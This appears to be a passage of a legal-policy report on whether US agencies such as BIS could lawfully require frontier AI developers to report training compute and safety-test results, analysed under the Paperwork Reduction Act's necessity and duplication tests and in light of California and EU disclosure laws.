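These are plausible reasons for wanting the results, but the approval didn't contain them. Under the proposed rule, BIS had to ask about red-team results every time, so it is hard to describe them as a few extra questions. The statement also explains that BIS keeps the burden low by using drop-down menus, check boxes and few open-ended questions, which it calls "typically the most time-consuming and low-yield format". An account of how testers got a model to attack a network, including their tools and number of attempts, would consist almost entirely of open-ended answers.

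The deadlines also fit poorly with what BIS had told OMB. OMB's regulation requires an agency to justify demanding a written answer in fewer than 30 days. BIS had said its surveys involved no such special circumstances, yet the rule gave companies 14 days for corrections and seven for clarifications. More fundamentally, Bullock pointed out that agencies had used section 705 mainly for one-time studies, including one of the AI industry in 1994, whereas the rule would have let BIS collect information indefinitely and change its questions and purposes as the technology changed.

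The generic statement also gives little reason to think BIS could have used the results. In 2025 BIS budgeted $576,876 a year for four employees to run up to three assessments at a time across all industries. It addressed duplication by asserting that the information was "unique and not available from any other source", and discussed only basic corporate data that companies already give to the Census Bureau. This would not have helped an OIRA reviewer determine how much of a red-team report was already in a system card.

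OIRA might have asked for more. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had followed its practice with microelectronics, it would have sent OIRA an AI-specific statement along with the questions, and that statement could have filled most of these gaps. BIS listed a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment", presumably the January 2024 survey, among the assessments it had conducted under the approval since the previous renewal. OIRA does not seem to have objected to the approach in principle, though accepting a single survey of an industry is a smaller step than accepting permanent quarterly reports.

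BIS received no comments when it sought to renew the generic approval in 2019, and one in 2025, which it described as non-responsive. The proposed rule drew far more useful comments during its 30-day comment period. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and Anthropic asked for more time to answer questions and for care in handling sensitive data. Companies could therefore challenge the proposal through ordinary rulemaking, but they had no document in which BIS applied the Act's tests to red-team results.

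### What remains of the authority

In October 2024, Bullock expected the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it. Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and BIS never put the rule into effect. On its survey website, BIS still cites the Defense Production Act and the 2012 order as the authority for its survey regulations, but not Order 14110, which the rule would have added.

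The revocation removed BIS's instructions but left its survey power intact, because that power comes from section 705 and the 2012 order. Trump has kept the 2012 order in use and amended it twice in 2026, most recently to change which departments may use certain energy powers, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), a Fingerlakes1.com staff report. BIS also still conducts surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America published an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturers about 3D printing for defense.

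A new AI survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act would depend on Congress renewing the statute. Most of the act expires without renewal, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list section 705 among the permanent provisions. The non-permanent provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. If the AI rule had been in force, a quarterly notice would have been due on October 15, during the lapse, and companies could have questioned whether they had to send it.

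Congress then extended the statute in stages to September 30, 2026. It very probably remains in force in early December, but not for long. In August the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension in its text of a stopgap funding bill, next to provisions that extend other programs to December 11. Trump signed the bill on September 2, and it funds the government until December 11 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). In October he also invoked the Defense Production Act for oil production (Jeyaretnam 2026), which suggests that the administration considers it in force.

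A House bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the statute by five years. If Congress passes neither that bill nor another short extension, BIS will probably lose its power to compel answers after December 11, even to surveys that OMB has approved.

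## The necessity test: what government would do with the information

An agency that wants reports from AI developers has to explain what it will do with them. The agency must first certify, under 44 U.S.C. 3506(c)(3)(A), that the collection is necessary for its functions and that the information has practical utility. Section 3508 then requires the director of OMB to decide the same question before approving the collection. If the director finds the collection unnecessary "for any reason", the agency may not go ahead. The Senate committee that reported the 1995 rewrite called need and practical utility "the Act's fundamental standards".

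OMB's regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public*, defines practical utility more strictly than the statute does. The regulation requires "actual, not merely the theoretical or potential, usefulness" and takes into account the information's accuracy, validity, adequacy and reliability. OMB also considers whether the use justifies the burden. A less important use could therefore justify requiring a compute figure that takes an hour to report than a red-team report that takes a month.

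The information can be for people outside the agency to use. If a rule makes companies publish information, OMB considers whether the people who receive it can make sense of it. An agency with few specialists could therefore defend a rule requiring companies to publish system cards by pointing to outside researchers who would read them. This defense wouldn't work for test details that are too dangerous to publish.

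### What Congress names and what the agency adds

The test is easier to pass when Congress has ordered the collection. Under section 1320.5(e) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements*, OMB treats any collection "specifically mandated by statute or court order" as necessary, but still judges for itself anything the agency adds at its own discretion. OMB has had this rule since 1983. OMB's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), which reissued the regulation, explains that an agency with a mandate must still submit its form for review, and that mandates leave agencies "with varying degrees of discretion".

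Suppose Congress requires frontier developers to send the Commerce Department their "safety evaluation results", in whatever form the department chooses. OMB could no longer object that the government has no use for such results. But Congress hasn't said how much detail to include or how often to report. The department drafts a form that asks for four things:

- the model's success rate on each test
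- the tools it had and the number of attempts it made
- transcripts of its ten most successful attacks
- an update every quarter

OMB could decide that Congress mandated only the first item and strike the rest. The department could reply that a success rate without its method isn't really a result, a good scientific argument that might not succeed legally. If the department lost, the mandate would still protect the report's existence, but the report would contain only the part that is hardest to interpret.

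Congress could avoid this by naming the details in the statute, but the list might soon become outdated as testing changes. The same problem arises with compute. A law that required "the total number of operations used in training" would establish that the total is necessary, but OMB could still question the need for a breakdown by stage of training, which may be more informative.

An agency can also gain some protection by writing its information requirements into a rule. OMB treats what a rule specifically requires as necessary if it approved the collection when the agency proposed the rule, or did not act when it had the chance. The Commerce Department could therefore put its four items in the rule and defend them once. Later forms would get new scrutiny only where they departed from the rule.

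This part of the regulation does not mention executive orders. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to collect red-team results, but section 705 of the Defense Production Act only allowed the department to collect information and did not require any particular question. On a literal reading, OMB could therefore have made its own assessment of every question in the 2024 proposal. OMB is a White House office and was unlikely to declare the president's own order unnecessary, but that protection lasts only while the president who gave the order is in office.

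### Compute as a trigger

Arguments about training compute often fail to distinguish its two uses. It serves as a trigger that determines which companies must report, and as a reported figure that is supposed to give officials information about a particular training run. Most of the published debate concerns the trigger, while the practical utility test mainly concerns the figure.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for the trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. They recommend raising that threshold to 10^26 and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training, and a cloud provider could help check it without seeing the model. They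 think a developer would usually know one to three weeks before starting the final round of pre-training that the model would cross the threshold. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Tests of a model's abilities can't give that much notice because they require a trained model.

The trigger also reaches few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a handful can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That advantage is shrinking. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. An agency that could make good use of 10 notices a year might leave most of 200 unread, so the reports would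 gradually lose practical utility if nobody updated the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year or tying it to the largest known runs.

The main objection to compute is that it's a weak proxy for what a model can do, and the evidence for this has grown. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, says pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Developers have since put much more into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch thinks the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though o1 also had more time to answer each question.

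GPT-5 is a more awkward example for anyone who wants to rank models by compute. It was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch expected total compute to start growing again once OpenAI had learned to use reinforcement learning on larger models. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) attributes major gains in capability to increases in reinforcement-learning compute.

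The total leaves out some of the relevant compute. In *distillation*, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and the usual count includes only the small model's training. Epoch cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities for 3 percent of the compute. A user can also get more from a finished model by letting it think for longer or try repeatedly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model used more compute while running. It concludes that thresholds are still useful for a first screening but can't be the whole regulatory system.

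Training methods are also becoming more efficient, though researchers disagree widely about how fast. Older estimates suggested that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold annual drop, based on models from 2023 to 2025. If a capability takes 10^26 operations this year, it would take about 3 × 10^25 next year at the older rate, and between 2 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 at MIRI's. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6-fold a year, but it holds the data and model size fixed, so it measures something narrower.

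These estimates matter most for companies catching up with the frontier, which could match last year's best models while staying well below the threshold. They matter less for identifying the frontier. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold improvement at small scale, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the rest seems to depend on scale, so the companies with the most compute also benefit most from better methods.

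The Center for Data Innovation's 2024 *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* asked for thresholds based on performance rather than compute. The center, part of a Washington think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, considered compute a poor measure of risk but accepted that the data would help the government understand the country's AI industry and its vulnerabilities. That concession matters under the Act because a figure can be a poor measure of danger and still be useful for something else. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid the problem by covering companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or compute. An agency could then drop compute as a trigger and still ask for it on the form.

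### What officials could do with a compute figure

If a company has already told the agency that a run will exceed 10^26 operations, the agency needs a separate reason to ask for the exact number. The most convincing reason is that it would help the agency decide which models to test first. Suppose the agency has enough staff to test six models a year and receives notice of 15 runs. One developer plans 3 × 10^26 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. Another plans 8 × 10^25 of each. The first run uses nearly twice as many operations in total, but the second uses about 27 times as many for reinforcement learning. If the agency is worried about hacking skills that models learn by practicing tasks, it might well test the second model first.

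A form that required developers to break down their compute by stage would therefore be easier to defend than one that required only a total, even though it would take longer to fill in. It could also list separately the compute used to generate training data or train a teacher model. Officials would also get the information in time to use it. They need to know about a run before the model is finished, and even a week's notice of a run that lasts months gives them time to prepare their tests.

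Officials can also check the compute figure itself if developers calculate it in two ways. Erben and colleagues propose asking for one estimate based on the hardware and another based on the model's size and data. In the earlier example, 30,000 chips could train a trillion-parameter model in a little over three months. If a company reported the same model and the same chips running for 200 days, the hardware estimate would be about twice the other one, and officials could ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the time.

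That requires agreement on what to count. According to Erben and colleagues, no standard method covers different designs and ways of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should count work twice if a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and whether it should count an experimental technique that made no difference. OMB's definition of practical utility includes reliability, so OIRA could reasonably send back a compute question that had no counting rules. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, had a similar concern about the 2024 proposal and asked BIS to adopt the counting principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed on (SIIA 2024).

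If BIS wanted to forecast demand for chips or electricity, data on the compute used in each reported run would leave out most of that demand. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows that most R&D compute spending goes to other work, such as experiments. If a reviewer asked BIS how it would use the figure, BIS might request each company's total research compute instead.

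The European experience suggests that such a reviewer would be useful. The EU had already made notification a legal duty when Erben and colleagues listed, among the unresolved challenges, what information would be useful to the authority at that stage. An American agency would have to answer that question before sending out the form.

### Comparing safety results

It is easier to think of decisions that evaluation results could change. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) gives the example of a report that a model has new cyber or biological capabilities, after which government experts could propose further tests or other safeguards. Officials could also warn hospitals and utilities to fix a type of software flaw before the model is released. Both responses depend on whether officials can tell what the result means.

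Consider two developers that use the same set of hacking tasks. One reports that its model solved 40 percent of them and the other reports 57 percent. The second model looks more dangerous. But suppose the first developer allowed one attempt at each task and the second allowed ten. If a model has an 8 percent chance of solving any task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is

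$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{10} \approx 0.57$$

So the second model could be five times less likely to succeed on a single attempt. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and a model that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Repeated attempts therefore usually help less than this formula implies, but they can still easily reverse a ranking.

The number of tasks in the test matters as well. If the first developer used only 40 tasks, its model solved 16 of them, and the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. With 400 tasks, the margin would be about 5 points. An official who saw the score rise from 40 to 48 percent in the next model couldn't tell from the 40-task test whether anything had changed.

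A more useful report might state that the model solved 16 of 40 tasks on its first attempt and 27 within ten attempts, that it had a debugger and internet access, that the developer had switched off its safeguards, and that experts spent 200 hours trying to improve the result. Those 200 hours are part of what testers call *elicitation*, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. If testers put little effort into elicitation, a low score may reflect that rather than the model's limits. With this information, an official could decide whether to accept the result, ask for a better test or run one.

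Even a carefully measured test score applies to only one set-up of a model. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's Claude Code makes the Claude model far more capable at programming by connecting it to outside tools and databases, without using more training compute. If a developer tested only the model without these connections, its report would understate what customers could do with the product.

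In a 2024 letter to BIS, SIIA said that benchmarks were imperfect proxies, that developers might game them, and that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was at an early stage. It also warned that BIS could collect so much data that the information became less valuable. But it asked for more open-ended questions on some subjects, so that companies could explain their safety practices properly. A form could meet both concerns by having a few fixed fields, such as the number of attempts, the tools and the state of the safeguards, with room for an explanation beside them.

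Whether results from different companies must be comparable depends on how the agency will use them. To rank models or track the whole industry, the agency needs all developers to run the same test, and they may then train their models to do well on it. If the agency only wants to decide whether one model deserves a closer look, comparing it with the same developer's previous model may be enough. An agency that stated this purpose could let companies use their own tests. A form that asked for "all evaluation results" without stating a purpose would probably collect many results that suited neither use.

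### Who would read the reports

Good results are of little use to officials who don't understand them. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving these reports needs technical competence, secure systems, the authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize the government's lack of technical expertise more bluntly. BIS budgeted for four employees to handle all its industrial surveys, which would not have reassured an OIRA reviewer concerned about whether it had enough staff to read the red-team reports.

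BIS could have answered the necessity question by naming another user for the information. Section 3510 allows one agency to give another the information it collects, unless another law forbids it, and the penalties for unlawful disclosure then apply to the receiving agency's employees too. BIS could collect the results and pass them to the testers at CAISI. But a general intention to share them wouldn't show actual use. CAISI would need people with time to read the reports, and BIS would need to know how quickly CAISI would respond if it found something alarming.

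This is probably where the necessity test would do the most good, because a legislature can easily require a report and forget to fund staff to read it. The test could also create a circular problem, in which an agency struggles to get money for specialists before it has any reports, then fails to get the reports approved because it has no specialists. OIRA can approve a collection for less than three years, so it could grant a one-year approval and ask for evidence of use at renewal.

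### Early warning

The requirement of actual use is hardest to apply to information that may matter only once. Suppose an agency receives 40 notices of large training runs over three years, reads them all and never has to intervene. When it asks OMB to renew the collection, a skeptical reviewer could say that the notices have had no effect. But the next notice might concern the first model that could carry out a major cyberattack by itself. The agency can't demonstrate that notice's usefulness in advance, and a strict reviewer could dismiss it as "theoretical or potential".

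The best reply is that monitoring is one of the agency's functions. A bank examiner who reads a healthy balance sheet has used it, even though nothing happens to the bank. Likewise, an official who reads a training notice and decides that the model doesn't need testing has used the notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that gathering evidence is arguably the chief task of frontier AI regulation for now, since experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. Uneventful reports also provide a baseline, because an official can recognize a sudden jump in hacking ability only by knowing what earlier models could do.

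This reply depends on the agency's functions. If Congress set up an office and told it to monitor frontier AI, the office could rely on that instruction directly. BIS would have had to connect its monitoring to the defense industry, which is easier for cyberattacks on military suppliers than for a chatbot that manipulates teenagers. The FTC could justify asking about the chatbot more easily than BIS could.

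An agency could also cite "monitoring" to justify collecting anything at all, including every internal message about a model. To prevent that, OIRA could ask the agency what it is looking for and what it would do if it found it. The agency might say that if a model's success rate on certain tasks rose by more than 20 percentage points over its predecessor's, government testers would examine the model within 30 days. Every report would then have a definite use, even if it led to no further action. The agency would also have to think about its response before an emergency.

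Such a rule works only for dangers that somebody has already thought of. The 2024 proposal included a broad request for other safety information. This kind of question is the hardest to justify under the Act, but also the most likely to turn up something unexpected. A more defensible version would ask developers to describe any test result that made them delay, restrict or change a model. Such a response would show that the company took the result seriously, but the question would miss warnings that the company overlooked or chose to ignore. OMB can reject part of a form and approve the rest, so a reviewer who wanted a shorter form could easily start by deleting an open question like this, unless Congress had specifically required it.

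## The duplication test: what counts as otherwise reasonably accessible

An agency may have a good use for information and still not need to request it. Developers publish system cards, file documents with California, keep other documents ready for European officials and, in several cases, let federal testers examine their models. A company could cite any of these to object that a federal report would only repeat what it has already disclosed. The Act supports that objection when the agency can reasonably get the same information some other way. An agency often can for published test scores, but mostly can't for training runs in progress or models that companies use only internally.

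### The wording

Section 3506(c)(3)(B) of title 44 of the U.S. Code requires an agency to certify that its collection is "not unnecessarily duplicative of information otherwise reasonably accessible to the agency". The words "unnecessarily", "reasonably" and "to the agency" each limit the objection that a collection duplicates existing information.

The word "unnecessarily" allows an agency to request information it can already get if it has a reason to. For example, it might want a company to take legal responsibility for a figure the company has already published. Knowingly giving a federal agency a false figure can be a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001. Publishing the same figure in a system card usually isn't, though it may violate consumer-protection law or a state AI law.

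*Otherwise* accessible means the agency can get the information by some route other than the proposed collection. A report on training compute is therefore not a duplicate merely because the developer has already worked out the figure for European regulators and has the document on file. The agency would still have to ask the developer for that document, and that request would itself be the collection. Having the file on hand does make the report easier to produce, which matters to the burden test.

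The word *reasonably* makes cost, delay and legal obstacles relevant. An agency might eventually obtain a figure by negotiating with a foreign regulator for six months, but few people would call that reasonable access if the training run lasts three months.

*To the agency* means that somebody else's access isn't enough. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, may be unable to obtain a classified test result held by the National Security Agency. The Act doesn't define "unnecessarily", "otherwise" or "reasonably accessible", so these readings rest on the words' ordinary meaning.

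The original test was narrower. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-511* (1980) required agencies to eliminate collections that sought "information available from another source within the Federal Government". It also created a Federal Information Locator System, a directory that described what each agency collected but did not contain the data. Officials would use the directory to compare a planned form with existing ones.

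The 1995 wording has no such limit to federal sources, so a state filing or a company's website can now count. An agency would have a weak case for keeping the old limit based on the Act's earlier legislative history. The U.S. Senate committee wanted that history to remain a guide to the Act's meaning, but it was referring to provisions that the rewrite merely restated, and Congress changed this one. The committee also said that one purpose of the 1995 Act was to get federal and state governments to work together to reduce the burden of their information activities, which favors using state filings where an agency can get them.

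OMB's regulation is stricter on its face than the statute. Under section 1320.5(d)(1) of the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency must show that it has taken "every reasonable step" to ensure that the collection "is not duplicative of information otherwise accessible to the agency". This duplication test omits the statute's words "unnecessarily" and "reasonably". But CustomsMobile's *Agency certifications for proposed collections of information* shows that the certification agencies sign under section 1320.9 keeps the statute's wording.

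The difference in wording between the statute and section 1320.5 could matter in a close case, such as when a developer has published a compute figure and the agency wants the same figure signed by an executive. Under the statute, the agency can argue that the duplication is necessary. Under section 1320.5, a reviewer could object to the duplication even if it is necessary. The agency would then have to argue that a figure someone can be prosecuted for falsifying is different information from an unsigned one. A court would probably follow the statute's wording over the regulation's, but OMB would review the request first.

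The same part of the regulation forbids an agency from saving itself money by shifting disproportionate costs onto the public. If an official could copy the scores from 15 system cards in an afternoon, the agency would have trouble defending a form that required 15 companies to retype those scores.

### The Defense Production Act's own test

A new BIS survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act would also have to pass the duplication test in 50 U.S.C. 4555(b). That provision requires the president to issue regulations that let officials use the survey power only after a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry and the government is assured that "no adequate and authoritative data are available" from a federal "or other responsible agency".

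This test counts fewer sources than the Paperwork Reduction Act does. A company's system card or a research group's compute estimate could not block a survey under this clause, because neither comes from an agency. California's Office of Emergency Services is arguably a "responsible agency", and the European Union's AI Office might be. The clause also sets an explicit standard of quality, so BIS could reject another agency's figure as inadequate. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, BIS would have to argue that unreliable information isn't really accessible.

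In another respect, the clause is broader than the Paperwork Reduction Act, because it has no threshold of ten respondents. If BIS used section 705 to send seven developers a letter asking for their training compute, it might avoid the Paperwork Reduction Act altogether, but it would still have to make sure that no other agency had adequate data. A survey of ten or more companies would have to satisfy both tests, so BIS couldn't ignore system cards just because the Defense Production Act allows it to.

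### How agencies answer the question in practice

Under item 4 of the supporting statement that OMB requires with each proposed collection, the agency must describe its efforts to identify duplication and "show specifically why any similar information already available cannot be used or modified". This goes beyond the statute because the agency must account for similar information as well as exact duplicates.

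The Department of Health and Human Services' guidance, *Departmental Procedures for Review of Information Collection Requests* (1998), gives staff several ways to address duplication. Those who know a field well may say that they made no formal search and describe their contacts instead. If nothing similar exists, "it is fine to state that this is the case". If something does, the agency should acknowledge it and explain why it won't do. This last case would apply to a frontier AI form, because system cards are plainly similar to a report on safety tests. The agency would have to go through them and identify what was missing.

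Agencies have often done much less. *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2005), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 12 approved collections at four agencies. The duplication standard applied to 11 of them. Agencies fully supported their claims to have met it in two cases, partly supported them in two, and gave no real support in seven. The Internal Revenue Service used the same sentence for all three of its collections, "We have attempted to eliminate duplication within the agency wherever possible," but didn't describe the attempt. Its officials told GAO that they had no reason to contact other agencies because no other agency collects tax data.

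One of the partly supported cases is closer to the situation in AI. The Labor Department was surveying users of a new national service that matched employers with job candidates with disabilities. It acknowledged that states and disability organizations ran similar services, but said it knew of no survey that would duplicate its own. GAO objected that the department hadn't discussed whether it could combine the existing information to meet at least part of its need. An AI agency would make the same mistake if it mentioned California's filings without discussing whether they could meet part of its own need.

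Short denials of duplication are still easy to find. In one supporting statement on omb.report, a website that republishes agencies' submissions, an agency says its survey information "is not available from any other source". BIS used much the same words in its generic approval for industrial surveys. Such an answer may be acceptable under HHS's standard if it is true, but it lacks the evidence of a search that GAO's standard requires.

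Twelve collections are too few to give a failure rate for the whole government. OMB also objected that GAO had not shown that poor support led to any useless or unnecessarily burdensome collection. But OMB had approved all 12, which suggests that reviewers seldom reject a form over a weak answer about duplication. The agencies' reviewers told GAO that management gave the work low priority and few resources. An AI reporting rule would probably get closer scrutiny, because the companies required to file can afford lawyers to read the supporting statement and list every document it omits.

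They would have to make that case to the agency and to OMB. According to *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a guide by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), no court can review OMB's decision to approve or not act on a collection in a rule. A developer that lost the duplication argument at OMB therefore couldn't ask a judge to overturn the approval on that ground, so judges have few chances to interpret "reasonably accessible".

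### When one source can replace another

The statute's wording, together with the requirement that information be usable in time, suggests five questions to ask about any proposed substitute:

- Does the information exist anywhere outside the proposed report?
- Is it the same item, about the same model at the same stage?
- Can the agency get it before it has to act?
- Do the law and any relevant contracts let the agency have it?
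- Is it reliable enough for the decision the agency has to make?

Neither Congress nor OMB has set out the test in this form. A source that fails on any of these points can't replace a report, though it may let the agency shorten one.

Whether an outside estimate is reliable enough depends on how the agency plans to use it. Suppose outsiders know that a model has a trillion parameters, but can say only that its developer trained it on between 10 and 30 trillion tokens. The formula of six operations per parameter per token gives a range of 6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 operations. That estimate would be good enough for an economist who wanted a rough picture of the industry, but not for an official deciding whether the model had crossed a legal threshold of 10^26, because the threshold falls inside the range. An estimate of 4 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 would be just as imprecise in proportion, but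 it would settle the question because the whole range is above the threshold.

### What developers publish

System cards are the strongest candidates for information that is "otherwise reasonably accessible." Anyone can read them, and they describe models that companies have released. An agency that wanted only the headline scores would have no good reason to ask developers for them again.

But the agency would also need to know how the developer ran the tests. If a card gives the numbers of tasks and attempts but leaves out the tools and safeguards, the agency can copy what is there and ask only for the rest, which shortens the form without losing any information.

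Omitted tests are a bigger problem. Suppose a developer runs 12 tests of hacking ability and publishes the results of eight. Everything in the card may be accurate, but an official reading it can't tell that four results are missing or whether they were alarming. Asking the company to list its unpublished tests could hardly duplicate the card. Answering would also take little work, since the developer would only have to compare its records with the card.

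Developers normally publish the card when they release the model, so it doesn't help an agency that wants to act before then. The agency might describe the same test results as accessible for tracking the industry but inaccessible for early warning. To persuade OMB, it would have to choose its purpose before drafting the form.

Disclosure of training compute has varied much more. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count (175 billion) and number of training tokens (300 billion), from which anyone could calculate that training took about 3 × 10^23 operations. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, outsiders such as Epoch AI still had to estimate its training compute.

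Epoch's estimates are valuable because they apply one method to many companies. They are also free, so an agency should at least consult them before drafting a form. But an estimator infers compute from clues such as a model's price and speed, the developer's known data centers and its staff's public remarks. These clues provide little information about failed runs, experiments or how a company divided its compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. An agency that needed a breakdown by stage would therefore have a strong case that its request did not duplicate a total Epoch had already published.

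McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) complained in *AI Model Registries* that governments had to rely on what developers volunteered. State and European laws have since made some disclosure compulsory, but mostly not to federal agencies.

### What California and Brussels can pass on

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The larger companies must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

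The law also requires two kinds of confidential filing with the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The larger companies must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

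A federal agency can read the published documents, but its access to the confidential ones is less certain. SB 53 allows the office and the state's attorney general to send incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but a federal agency can't force them to do so. The same clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, which would give a federal agency the most information about unreleased models. Another part of the law requires the office to restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know, so the agency's right to see them is even less clear.

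The law does not require developers to state a model's training compute, although compute determines which companies it covers. A developer that publishes the required documents therefore reveals that it has exceeded 10^26 operations at least once, but not by how much.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027, so no filings exist yet. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same broad subjects of transparency, safety frameworks and incidents. For each state, a federal lawyer would have to find out which office receives the filing and whether that office may share it. If access in all three states depends on whether the state agrees, the agency can reasonably say that it lacks dependable access. It could then ask developers for a copy of whatever they file with a state, so that they don't have to write a fourth account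 of the same incident.

The European Union requires the fullest records. Under Article 53 and Annex XI of its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes the training time and the computing resources used, such as the number of operations. If the model poses systemic risk, the documentation must also cover evaluation methods and results and any adversarial testing. A single file could contain most of what an American agency might ask about a released model.

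An American agency would still have difficulty getting that file. The developer has to supply it when the EU's AI Office requests it, so the office holds only the files it has asked for. Article 78 of the law lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. An American agency without such an arrangement would have to request the document from the developer. Under the ordinary meaning of "otherwise", that request would be a new collection and not a duplicate, even if the developer wrote nothing new to answer it.

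European law also requires companies to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the compute threshold for systemic risk. This notice is the closest existing equivalent to a report on a training run in progress. But the same restrictions on sharing apply, so an American official would probably learn of the run sooner by asking the company.

### Other testers, investors and federal agencies

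CAISI, which tests models under voluntary agreements, is the best existing source of reliable results because federal employees produce them. BIS is in the same department as CAISI, so it should be able to get those results fairly easily. The FTC might not find it as easy, since it is an independent commission.

Whether another agency can get the results depends largely on what confidentiality the government promised the developers. OMB's regulation discourages agencies from offering confidentiality that "unnecessarily impedes sharing of data with other agencies for compatible confidential use". This rule applies to collections that need OMB approval, and CAISI's agreements with five developers fall below the usual threshold for approval. CAISI may therefore have been free to promise more confidentiality than an agency with an approved form could. If it did, a second agency could argue that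 the results were inaccessible and ask the developers for them directly, which is the kind of repeat request the duplication test is meant to prevent.

Section 3510 lets agencies share the information they collect, and lets OMB's director order them to share it unless another law forbids it. A promise in a voluntary agreement isn't clearly such a law. But developers who saw the government break its promise could stop cooperating, so this way of getting access might work only once.

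CAISI's results also can't replace the developer's own, even for the same model. Suppose federal testers find that a model solves 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks, while the company's team has recorded 55 percent on the same tasks. The gap would suggest that the federal testers had not drawn out the model's full ability, perhaps because they had less time or weaker tools. If the agency relied on CAISI's figure and never asked for the company's, it would underestimate the model. This is the clearest case of a necessary duplicate, since officials need both figures to see the gap.

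Reports by outside evaluators have a similar value and some additional weaknesses. An independent group may test a model more skeptically than its developer would, but it usually chooses its own subjects and tests only the models it can get. If it works under a nondisclosure agreement, it may need the developer's consent to publish, which would give the developer some control over its public report too. An agency should read these reports before writing a form, and could accept one in place of the company's account of the same test if the evaluator described its methods fully.

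Securities filings help least. Public companies report their capital spending and main business risks, and the penalties for misreporting give them good reason to be accurate. Investors learn roughly how much a company spends on data centers, but securities law has no specific requirement to report the number of operations in a training run or a model's success rate at making weapons. A large company's accounts also combine AI training with cloud services, advertising and its other uses of computing. Officials could still use these filings to check what developers report. If a developer reported a fivefold increase in training compute while its spending on computing stayed flat, officials would have reason to ask about the discrepancy.

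The five kinds of information give quite different results:

| Information | Best existing source | What is missing | Would a federal question duplicate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a released model | The developer's own figure if it gives one, otherwise an outside estimate | Several leading developers give none, and an estimate may be severalfold too high or low | Yes, if a published figure follows the agency's counting rules. Usually no. |
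| Compute of a run in progress | Notices to the European Commission | A dependable way for American officials to see them in time | No |
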